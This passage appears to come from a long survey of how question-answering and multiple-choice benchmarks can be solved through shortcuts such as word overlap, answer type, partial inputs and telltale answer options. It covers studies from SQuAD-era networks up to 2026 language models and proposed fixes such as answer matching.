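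On NewsQA, the same program had an F1 of 37.6 and an exact match score of 25.8. NewsQA is harder for every system, so these low scores don't by themselves show that it resists matching much better. FastQA had an F1 of 56.4 on NewsQA, so the bag-of-words program reached two-thirds of FastQA's score there, compared with about three-quarters on SQuAD.

The bag-of-words program does more than match text. It learns from thousands of training answers, so it also picks up the crowdworkers' habits, such as how long their answers tend to be. A similar program built for a new benchmark will measure those habits along with word overlap and answer type.

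FastQA uses the same word-in-question feature, but processes the passage with a recurrent network, which takes in the words in order and keeps a running memory of them. It lacks the elaborate component that most systems of the time used to compare each question word with each passage word. When Weissenborn and colleagues added one, F1 on SQuAD rose by only about 2 points.

The word-in-question feature made far more difference. Marking each passage word with a 1 or a 0, according to whether it was in the question, raised a plain recurrent network's F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. One possible explanation is that the network just looks for clusters of 1s. Weissenborn and colleagues suggest instead that the marks let it focus on the relevant parts of the passage. Without them, it processes the passage with no information about the question, and has to store the context of every word in case it matters.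 People would also do worse if they heard the question only after reading the passage.

### Do the stronger networks follow the same heuristic?

Weissenborn and colleagues examined FastQA's output and judged that the heuristic accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers, and that 35 of 55 mistakes came from applying it too simply. They concluded that FastQA, and probably other models with similar scores, had mostly learned the heuristic.

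The correct answers are weak evidence of matching, because a careful reader would have given them too. The mistakes are stronger evidence, since a reader would not have put Fresno's record low in July. But the samples are small (the 95 percent interval for 35 out of 55 runs from about 50 to 75 percent), and someone who expects to find matching will tend to see it.

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, tried to remove that bias. They took the answers of six leading systems (single and combined versions of three networks) to all 10,570 development questions. All six gave an exact answer to 56 percent of the questions, which Rondeau and Hazen called easy. They then tested whether features a computer can extract, such as the number of question words within ten words of the answer, could predict which questions were easy. Unlike a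 search through mistakes alone, this test shows when a supposed cause of failure is just as common among the successes.

Prediction quality here is the chance that a randomly chosen easy question gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen question of any other kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Measures of how hard the passage is for people to read reached 0.54. The number of question words near the answer reached 0.60 by itself, and combining such counts with answer type and the number of competing phrases reached 0.71.

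Accuracy varied widely with the type of answer. All six systems were exactly right on 83 percent of questions with a date as the answer, 70 percent for people, 69 percent for places and 44 percent where the answer was not a name, date or number. One "when" question they all missed was "When will Roman numerals be used again to denote the Super Bowl number?" The right answer is "Super Bowl LI", but they all chose the only date in the passage, June 4, 2014, when the league announced the change.

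Rondeau and Hazen conclude that the systems act as if they list the phrases of an acceptable type and return the one with the most question words nearby, though they doubt that the networks literally work this way. A figure of 0.71 supports the weaker claim that the two clues help to predict what the systems find easy. The clues leave a good deal unexplained, some of it perhaps because the features were deliberately crude. For example, "game" and "games" counted as different words.

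Later networks seem to depend less on these clues. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) estimates how much accuracy a model loses on questions where a given shortcut doesn't apply. For ELECTRA-large, a 2020 network that scored 89 percent exact match on questions like those in its training data, the loss was at least 5 percent where the answer was not close to the question's words and at least 1.5 percent where the answer was not the first phrase of the right type.

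### Twelve datasets compared

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, checked twelve datasets for both clues. They tested answer type alone by giving a neural network only the first one, two or four words of each question. They tested word overlap much as Wadhwa's group did, by counting how often the answer was in the sentence with the most question words. The table shows four of the datasets, with BiDAF as the network. QAngaroo is a set of multi-step questions written as database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England".

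| | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA | QAngaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, whole question | 77.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| F1, first four words | 44.6 | 44.4 | 25.0 | 49.1 |
| F1, first two words | 25.0 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 48.0 |
| F1, first word | 14.9 | 23.8 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Answer in most similar sentence (%) | 76.3 | 46.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 |
| F1, "hard" questions | 45.2 | 40.9 | 32.5 | 2.6 |
| "Hard" questions (% of all) | 15.7 | 30.0 | 59.8 | 36.9 |

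A benchmark can be vulnerable to one of the two clues and not the other. Word overlap almost never finds the answer in QAngaroo, yet BiDAF does about as well with the first word of the question as with all of it. A program that only ranked sentences by overlap would have missed this weakness. NewsQA is less vulnerable than SQuAD to word overlap but more vulnerable to the use of the first few words, although its questions average only eight words to SQuAD's twelve, so four words are half of a typical NewsQA question.

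Word overlap doesn't fully explain performance on SQuAD either. BiDAF still had an F1 of 66.4 when the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question, compared with 80.6 when it was inside.

Sugawara and colleagues call a question hard if its answer is outside the passage sentence most similar to the question and BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words. On SQuAD, BiDAF's F1 fell from 77.2 on all questions to 45.2 on the hard ones. The lower figure should not be read as the model's true reading score, because BiDAF helped choose the hard questions and part of the drop comes from removing many it would have answered correctly.

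QAngaroo is the clearest case. BiDAF gives nearly the same answers from two words as from the whole question, so removing the questions it got right from two words leaves mostly ones it gets wrong, which almost guarantees an F1 as low as the 2.6 it scored. Another network scored 4.3 percent on the hard questions of MCTest, a set of children's stories with four answer options per question, where blind guessing would score 25 percent. Difficulty alone doesn't make a model do much worse than chance, so the low score comes from how the hard questions were selected.

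For SQuAD, one can roughly separate the two effects. Requiring the answer to be outside the most similar sentence lowers F1 by 11 points, from 77.2 to 66.4. Also requiring the model to score zero when it sees only the first two words of the question lowers F1 by another 21. Only the second requirement uses the model's own answers, so up to two-thirds of the fall could come from the selection. This split is approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. They imply an average F1 above 100 for the questions removed at the second step. It would be fairer to choose the hard questions with one model and score a different model on them. Sugawara and colleagues advise against using the hard questions as a new benchmark, since filtering can introduce new biases.

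They also read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset and noted the simplest skill that would give the answer. Weighting each sample by the share of questions it represents gives an estimate for the whole dataset. On SQuAD, about 21 percent of questions have only one candidate answer of the right type in the passage, and word matching is enough for another 39 percent. Together these make up about 60 percent of SQuAD, compared with 34 percent of NewsQA and 27 percent of TriviaQA. With only 60 questions per dataset, each estimate could be off by about 15 points, but the datasets rank in the same order as they do by overlap counts.

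The reading also showed that, by the same weighting, nearly 40 percent of NewsQA questions have several right answers, but the reference lists only some of them. For a question about the name of a flight, "93" is marked correct but "Flight 93" is not. NewsQA therefore seems harder to solve by matching than it is, partly because the scoring is too strict.

### Is matching a kind of reading?

One could object that none of this is a flaw. People who look something up also seem to scan for the name in the question and then look near it for a date, and Sugawara and colleagues include word matching in their list of reading skills.

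But reading tests don't have to reward matching this much. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) used 800 questions adapted from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. A program that chose the option whose words best matched the passage scored 25.6 percent when it compared spelling and 27.3 percent when it compared meaning, about the same as guessing among four options. People scored 77.9 percent. On *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice benchmark with long texts, a similar program scored 26.6 percent.

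These benchmarks differ from SQuAD in more than difficulty. People wrote their wrong options and could make sure these also used words from the text, whereas the only competing answers in a SQuAD passage are the names and dates that happen to be in it. Many exam questions are also about more than a single fact. Despite these differences, a student who could only match words would fail the exam but get most of the way to a respectable 2016 score on SQuAD.

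A more serious objection is that the bag-of-words program reaches an F1 of only 56 on SQuAD and an exact match score below 50. It scores about 20 points below the best systems, which Weissenborn and colleagues take as a sign that a good system must do more than average words together. It is less clear what accounts for the extra points. A recurrent network is better at recognising names and finding where a phrase begins and ends, and both improve matching without any deeper reading. If the heuristic covers 44 of every 50 answers that FastQA gets right, most of those 20 points come from better matching. A simple matching program's score is then a lower limit on what matching can achieve on a benchmark.

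## Hiding the question or the passage

A matching program compares the question with the passage, so it needs both. On some benchmarks, a model can find many of the answers with only one of the two. Researchers check for this cruder weakness with a partial-input test, in which they hide part of the input and score the model's answers.

### How to run the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out four steps:

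1. Choose the part of the input that the model will see.
2. Remove everything else from every example, both for training and for testing.
3. Train a fresh model on the shortened training examples.
4. Score it on the shortened test examples.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* points out that skipping the third step and giving incomplete examples to a model trained on complete ones would make the result hard to interpret. A low score could mean that the model needs the missing part, or just that it handles unfamiliar input badly. A model trained on incomplete examples has at least had a chance to learn any clues to the answer in the visible part.

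An extractive system can answer only by copying from a passage, so a hidden passage has to be replaced with other text. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) left the networks they tested unchanged and replaced the hidden part with uninformative text. To hide the question, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. To hide the passage, they used a random passage or, if the answer had to come from the passage, a string of random words with the possible answers scattered through it.

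The choice of filler can greatly change the result. For SQuAD, Kaushik and Lipton scattered the answers to all the questions about a paragraph among random words, and their network's F1 was 4.0. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* inserted the right answer at a random point in an unrelated passage. Twelve networks trained this way on SQuAD 2.0, the version that includes unanswerable questions, scored between 93.5 and 98.5. These networks may have learned to find the words that don't belong, since a phrase about Norman dukes stands out in a passage about the immune system.

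Neither number is strong evidence about SQuAD's questions. The high one probably reflects the inserted answer, and the low one may be partly due to the gibberish. Crowdworkers wrote up to five questions per paragraph, so a network that could recognise the scattered answers and picked one at random would be right about one time in five, but Kaushik and Lipton's network matched the answer exactly only 0.6 percent of the time.

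The last requirement is a chance level to compare the score with. For multiple-choice questions, this depends on the number of options. It can be high for benchmarks with unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, report that 5,945 of the 11,873 development questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, so a program that never answers scores 50 percent.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use a formula that takes chance into account. It gives the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

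R = 100 × (score on the altered input − chance) ÷ (score on the full input − chance)

R is 100 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it drops to chance. RoBERTa, a network from 2019, labelled 87.8 percent of the sentence pairs in one benchmark correctly. There are three possible labels, so chance is 33.3 percent. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 72.8 percent, so R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72. Dividing 72.8 by 87.8 would give 83 percent, but that ignores the third of answers RoBERTa could get right by guessing.

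### Five benchmarks with half the input missing

Kaushik and Lipton ran the test on five benchmarks. The simplest is bAbI. Weston, Bordes and colleagues generated it by simulating a few characters who walk around and pick things up (*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, 2015). It has 20 tasks, each meant to test one skill. In one example from the first task, Mary goes to the bathroom, John goes to the hallway, Mary goes to the office, and the question is where Mary is.

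A network that saw only the passage got more than 50 percent on 14 of the 20 tasks. Two of those 14 have yes-or-no questions, for which 50 percent is about chance, but the other 12 results are a problem for the benchmark. On six of the tasks that ask "where", the network scored 15 to 18 percent when it saw only the question, close to the 17 percent expected from guessing among the simulation's typical six locations. When it saw only the passage, it scored 50 to 94 percent. This must be partly because a short passage mentions only some of the locations.

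On the task about characters' motives, a model given only the passage scored 100 percent. In one sample passage, Daniel is hungry, and the question is where he goes. The answer is the kitchen, which a model can guess without seeing the question. On the task about sizes, a model given only the question scored 91 percent, compared with 93 percent for the full input. One question in this task is whether a cupboard will fit in a box.

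However, a partial score close to the full score doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed. On a task that requires combining three facts, the network scored 60 percent without the question and 39 percent with it. The network had evidently failed to learn the task, so its full score of 39 percent is a poor baseline.

The table shows the other four benchmarks. The last column applies the retained-share formula to the better of the two partial scores. SQuAD's figures are F1 and the rest are accuracy.

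| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Chance | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | 4.1 | 14 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 | 3.8 | 47 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 32 | 58 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 10 | 63 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 10 | 72 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 | 10 | 108 |
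| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 10 | 104 |

All except SQuAD are fill-in-the-gap tests. In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the "question" is the next sentence with a word missing. The network did slightly better on verbs and prepositions without the story than with it, which isn't surprising, since the rest of a sentence usually shows which preposition is missing. Kaushik and Lipton also found that, on most word types, a network given only the last of the 20 sentences did about as well as one given all of them.

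They considered CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank tests. Its makers replaced all names with codes, so a model can't use what it has learned about particular people. But a network given only the passage, without the question, still picked the right name 38 percent of the time. Passages contain 26 coded names on average, so this is about ten times the chance rate.

Who-did-What is the closest of these tests to a "who" question. In *Who did What*, Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) removed a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and asked for the missing name on the basis of another article about the same events. Simple rules could answer many of these questions. For example, choosing the person the article mentioned most often was right 61 percent of the time. The researchers therefore discarded half of the questions, choosing which to remove so that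 the accuracy of four such rules fell to 32 or 33 percent, about chance.

Even after the filtering, a network that saw only the passage scored 52.2 percent, more than the 47 percent that Onishi and colleagues report for a program that matches words between question and passage. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their network memorised facts about particular people, since the same names recur in the news. For example, one question says that a football manager may let someone leave if "the Bulgaria striker" is unhappy, and the options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov. Anyone who knows that Berbatov is Bulgarian can answer without the article.

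### Why SQuAD passes

Word overlap alone identifies the right sentence for about 80 percent of SQuAD's questions, and Weissenborn's group built a bag-of-words program that had an F1 of 56. Kaushik and Lipton, however, call SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task.

These results don't conflict. Word overlap is a relation between the question and the passage, so a partial-input test, which hides one of them, can't detect this shortcut, however much it helps on a benchmark. An overlap test can also miss shortcuts that a partial-input test detects, so a benchmark needs both. On QAngaroo, for example, overlap is almost useless, but models do nearly as well with one word of the question as with all of it.

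Feng and colleagues make the general point with an artificial dataset. They started from SNLI, a standard natural language inference dataset, and added a code word to each premise and each hypothesis so that the two codes together determine the label. For example, when the premise has code A, a hypothesis with code B is true, one with F is false, and one with D is neither. Each code appears equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its code, but a model that sees both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

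Real data contain weaker clues of the same kind. A network given only SNLI's hypotheses got 70.1 percent of the labels right. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of each premise, accuracy rose to 74.6 percent, so that noun was enough to solve about 15 percent of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. With the noun "camera", for example, the network correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" as false. In similar training examples, children near a camera were smiling.

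### Does a model with the full input ignore part of it?

A high partial-input score is also easy to misread, because a model that could answer correctly from part of its input may still use all of it.

Srikanth and Rudinger, who showed this with their edited examples, compare the test to teaching a person with examples that make cheating possible. Someone shown only part of each example has to cheat, but someone shown everything may learn to do the task properly. They conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning sign but doesn't settle whether the model is cheating. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction about language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a suspected cue while leaving the agent's error in place, and checks whether the judge's answer follows the cue.

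*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness* tested directly whether networks use the passage when answering factoid questions. It took questions that a network had answered, replaced each passage with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the network changed its answer. The network should change its answer, because the new passage almost never contains one. The networks did so in 97.6 to 99.5 percent of cases on SQuAD 2.0 and in at least 98.9 percent on NewsQA, but in only 47 to 82 percent on MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text.

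So the networks trained on factoid questions were using the passage, but they may only have been matching words. A random passage rarely shares many words with the question, and the team notes that a model relying entirely on word overlap could pass this test almost perfectly.

### Shuffled passages and shortened questions

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of five datasets. They then altered the test questions or passages in several ways without retraining the models. The table gives F1 scores for BERT and, in the last row, for a simple rule that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what".

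| | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
| Passage sentences shuffled | 70.5 | 38.7 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| First half of question | 36.4 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| First word of question | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| No question | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |
| First-entity rule | 30.0 | 25.2 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

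In the SQuAD 2.0 column, the model scores 49.5 with no question at all, which Sen and Saffari point out is 65 percent of its normal score. But this is slightly below the chance level, which is what a program would score by never answering. They do note that the score rises when the question is cut from one word to none, mainly because the model does better on unanswerable questions.

The same may be true of QuAC, in which one crowdworker questions another about a Wikipedia article. The model scored 20.2 without the question, and the models trained on the other four datasets scored between 20.2 and 21.6 on QuAC. These similar scores suggest that the models rarely found an answer and got credit mostly for unanswerable questions.

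Natural Questions is the clearest case of a model relying heavily on answer type. When Sen and Saffari gave the model just the first word of each question and the paragraph known to be relevant, which averages only 96 words, it scored an F1 of 50.3. The first-entity rule, which involves no learning, scored 35.9. Without the right paragraph, the question word would help much less.

Shuffling the sentences lowered scores by less than 10 points on three of the five datasets. Sen and Saffari reasonably conclude that many questions don't require understanding how a paragraph's sentences relate to each other. But this isn't evidence of word matching, because shuffling leaves each sentence intact, and a careful reader could still answer a question that depends on only one sentence.

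Sen and Saffari also retrained BERT after replacing 90 percent of the training answers with random strings from the passage. It still had an F1 of 32.1 on the answerable SQuAD questions and 19.4 on those in Natural Questions, but no more than 2.0 on the other datasets. They think this means some questions are trivial. However, about 8,700 correct SQuAD answers remained in the training set, and since the wrong ones were random, the correct ones were the only consistent pattern to learn. SQuAD and Natural Questions also have by far the shortest passages, which makes the pattern easier to find.

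Every model except the one trained on QuAC did worse on every other dataset than on its own. The model trained on Natural Questions, for example, dropped from 73.5 on its own test questions to 24.7 on NewsQA. Models trained on other datasets scored 39.4 to 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0, which is little evidence of success because a model that never answers would score 50.

The models' results on individual questions are better evidence of matching. More of the five models correctly answered an answerable question when more of its words appeared in the passage. When an unanswerable question shared more words with the passage, fewer models identified it as unanswerable. Those shared words should not make the question harder for a model that understood the passage.

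Finally, Sen and Saffari added words to the questions. Adding a filler word such as "really" or "actually" lowered F1 by 2 to 6 points. When they changed questions of the form "Who was the leader?" to "Who wasn't the leader?", four of the five models kept giving the original answer in 48 to 94 percent of cases. The SQuAD model did so less than 3 percent of the time, but probably not because it understood negation. In its training set, 85 percent of the questions containing "n't" and 89 percent of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so it could have learned to give no answer whenever it saw either.

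### Language models in 2026

A network trained from scratch in 2018 learned only from its training set, but a large language model has been trained on much of the web, possibly including the benchmark. If it does well on damaged input, it may be using a shortcut, memorized benchmark data or general knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate these explanations by removing whole classes of words, such as all the nouns, from the inputs to eight language models.

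Most of their evidence comes from sentence inference, not factoid questions. They compared MNLI with ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. With nouns removed, RoBERTa and the seven language models that answer directly retained 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Model size made little difference. OLMo 3 retained 68 percent on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70 percent with 32 billion.

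The exception was Grok 4.7, the only one of the eight models that reasons before it answers. It retained 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI. This result comes from one model on 400 examples per benchmark, so it's too early to say that reasoning removes the difference.

Damaged input can also bias a model towards one label, so that the model seems to have lost more information than it has. With nouns removed from the MNLI examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of them and kept only 22 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by subtracting each label's average score before choosing the highest, which raised the above-chance accuracy kept to 49 percent.

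To rule out memorization of the benchmark, they collected 368 new sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for 168 of these in MNLI's style. The same two models wrote hypotheses for another 148, but were told to avoid known clues, such as using "not" or "never" in hypotheses that contradict the premise. The remaining 52 came from revisions to Wikipedia articles. The table shows how much of their above-chance performance the tested models retained on the first two groups.

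| Words removed | MNLI style (%) | Without the clues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

With nouns removed but words like "not" left in place, all eight models did better on the MNLI-style pairs. That advantage reversed in all seven models tested with only the nouns and verbs, which leaves out words like "not". None of the models could have seen the pairs before, so memorization can't explain the pattern. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages, because most pairs had only one human annotator and the hypotheses without clues were longer.

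With nothing removed, the models correctly labeled 93 to 98 percent of the pairs that had no clues, so they can evidently make these inferences without a shortcut. The weakness is in MNLI, whose scores don't show whether a model made the inference or used the clues.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that provides excerpts from research papers with each question. Without the excerpts, the models retained 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance, most likely because they knew the biology. The wording of the questions didn't give the answers away, since a simple program trained on the questions alone did no better on the newest questions than always choosing the more common answer.

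The study tested factoid questions only in a brief check, on a separate set of 1,668 from BioASQ. If memory explained the results, removing an excerpt should hurt a model's performance less when that excerpt was in its training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for the excerpts in the public training data of an earlier OLMo model and found no reliable difference between those that appeared there and those that did not.

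Hiding the passage from a language model turns a reading test into a closed-book test. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, deal with this by first asking each model the questions without the passage and discarding those it gets right.

Some newer benchmarks, such as *EpiQAL* (2026), a set of questions about epidemiology, include scores for models that see no document. On EpiQAL's factual-recall questions, exact match fell to near zero for several models, including GPT-5-mini, so those questions require the document. Scores without the document were higher on the other two parts, where the answer options give away some information.

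## Guessing the answer from the options in multiple-choice tests

Many factual benchmarks now use multiple choice because it is easy to grade. Test writers have to make up the wrong answers, and these often differ from the right one in ways unrelated to the question. A model can therefore sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, give an example from ARC, a set of school science questions. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only these options, not the question, and chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The question was which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, so the engine is correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which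 is also correct, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

Length and format can give an answer away too. One biology question in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, asks which cell components bacteria lack. The right option lists six components and the other nine list three each. In a chemistry question from the same benchmark, the right answer is "0" and every other option ends in "J/K".

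### Training a classifier on the options

Both of those examples come from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, in which Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how common such clues are. They ran a partial-input test, training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the list of options without the question. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test questions and scored it on the other half.

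The last column of the table corrects for chance by giving (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance) as a percentage. A classifier that always answered this share of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would be expected to have the same accuracy.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance (%) | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 4 | 25 | 39 | 19 |
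| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 4 | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned-up part of HellaSwag) | 4 | 25 | 93 | 91 |

On MMMU-Pro, the classifier chose the correct option 51 percent of the time without seeing the image or the question. Adding options doesn't necessarily make guessing harder. MMLU-Pro uses extra wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, but the classifier did slightly better on it than on MMLU. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong answers written by language models are easier to tell from right ones. On a version of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the classifier scored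 61 percent.

They describe these accuracies as a lower bound on the share of questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The chance-corrected column estimates this bound better, because raw accuracy includes lucky guesses. Another classifier might find clues that this one missed, so a low score doesn't show that a benchmark is free of them. GoldenSwag was meant to exclude questions that models could answer from the options, and models did worse on it when simply asked to choose. But a classifier trained on the options scored 93 percent, more than on the original HellaSwag.

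Badly written options explain only part of these figures. The classifier is a language model that has already learned some facts, so when one option is true and the other is a popular myth, as can happen in TruthfulQA, it may pick the true one because it is true. It has also been trained on the habits of one benchmark's writers, which an ordinary model may not have learned. Qwen3-4B scored 41 percent on MMLU-Pro's options with this training and only 23 percent without it.

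### Letting the model answer freely

Chandak and colleagues propose a remedy they call answer matching, in which the model sees the question without the options and answers in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The response must contain at least as much information as the reference, so a response of "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but not the other way round. A number must be within 1 percent of the reference.

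The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase, so it doesn't need to be able to answer the question. Unlike exact match, this method can accept a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

To compare scoring methods, the researchers used Scott's π, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 70 percent of answers correct. They would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, π is (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.76.

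The table shows how well several methods agreed with a program that checks answers to competition mathematics problems. Each method graded the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, with no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
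| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85 percent of the errors in the multiple-choice row, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided.

For questions whose answers are words, two of the researchers graded about 800 free-form answers each on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The best models at matching answers to the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Because the humans also graded against the reference, this agreement shows that the models apply the reference well, but not that the reference is right.

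Without the answer options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models tested, and the best model scored 60 percent. The models' ranking also changed.

Answer matching doesn't suit every question. The researchers lost more than half of the questions when they kept only those that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. Questions about names, dates and numbers are more likely to qualify. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by listing several answers, which seems a real risk because the matching rule lets a response contain more than the reference answer.

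### Separating shallow guesses from good inferences

A model that guesses correctly from the options alone may be reasoning rather than matching surface patterns. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might instead infer that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can for that reason, in which case it has more or less answered the original question.

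BenchMarker, a program that checks multiple-choice benchmarks for flaws, tries to tell these two cases apart. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. GPT-5 also acts as judge, accepting a guessed question if it means the same as the original or if someone who could answer it could probably answer the original. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only when a majority of the three models choose the right option and the judge rejects their guessed questions.

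This rule greatly reduces the number of apparent shortcuts:

| Benchmark | Right from options alone (%) | Counted as shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | 84 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| SuperGPQA | 27 | 10 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22 | 20 |

GPT-5's judgments matched human labels on 82 percent of 271 questions, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other on a sample of 50 (84 percent). A judge that never reported a shortcut would have matched the labels 64 percent of the time.

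The rule can be wrong in two ways. A model that remembers a benchmark can recall the missing question, and the judge will treat that as good inference. BenchMarker also found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's questions online, so the fall from 83 to 6 percent may be partly due to memory. A model could also choose an option for a shallow reason and still guess the question correctly afterwards.

This method can also overcount shortcuts, because a lucky choice followed by a bad guess at the question counts as one. The models were right 22 percent of the time on AQuA, where random guessing among the five options would be right 20 percent of the time, so most of the shortcuts reported there are probably luck.

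Balepur, Desai and Rudinger instead read 180 explanations that three models wrote when answering ARC questions from the options alone. Some gave shallow reasons, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the question. The inferred question matched the original 83 percent of the time when the model chose correctly, compared with 9 percent when it chose wrongly. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. These explanations passed three standard checks, including whether they mentioned clues that the researchers had planted, but the researchers treat them only as soft evidence.

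### Rebuilding hidden medical questions

A model that can rebuild a question from its options may be inferring it or remembering it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tried to find out which in *From Small to Large*. Their main analysis covers twelve models on four medical benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, with 2,576 questions in total, they also showed each model only the options and asked it to write the question. They left out the fourth, whose options are always yes, no and maybe and so reveal nothing about the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each rebuilt question matched the original.

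The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, rebuilt 26.8 and 25.9 percent of the questions, and the weakest rebuilt 9.3 percent. When shown the full question, the models averaged 88.4 percent on the questions they could rebuild and 81.0 percent on the others. This 7.4-point gap could mean that they had seen some of the questions in training. But Nananukul and Kejriwal caution that question difficulty could also explain it, because an easier question is easier both to answer and to rebuild.

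Their follow-up checks suggest that the models inferred the questions rather than remembered them. Another language model checked 120 of the accepted reconstructions twice. Both times, it classified 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This evidence is fairly weak, because the models that wrote the reconstructions had been told not to invent patient details. In a separate test, the models were given the first half of a question and asked to complete it word for word. Telling them which benchmark it came from made no difference on average.

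Whatever the explanation, rebuilding questions accounts for only a small part of the scores. For each model, between 56 and 71 percent of the questions were ones it answered correctly but could not rebuild.

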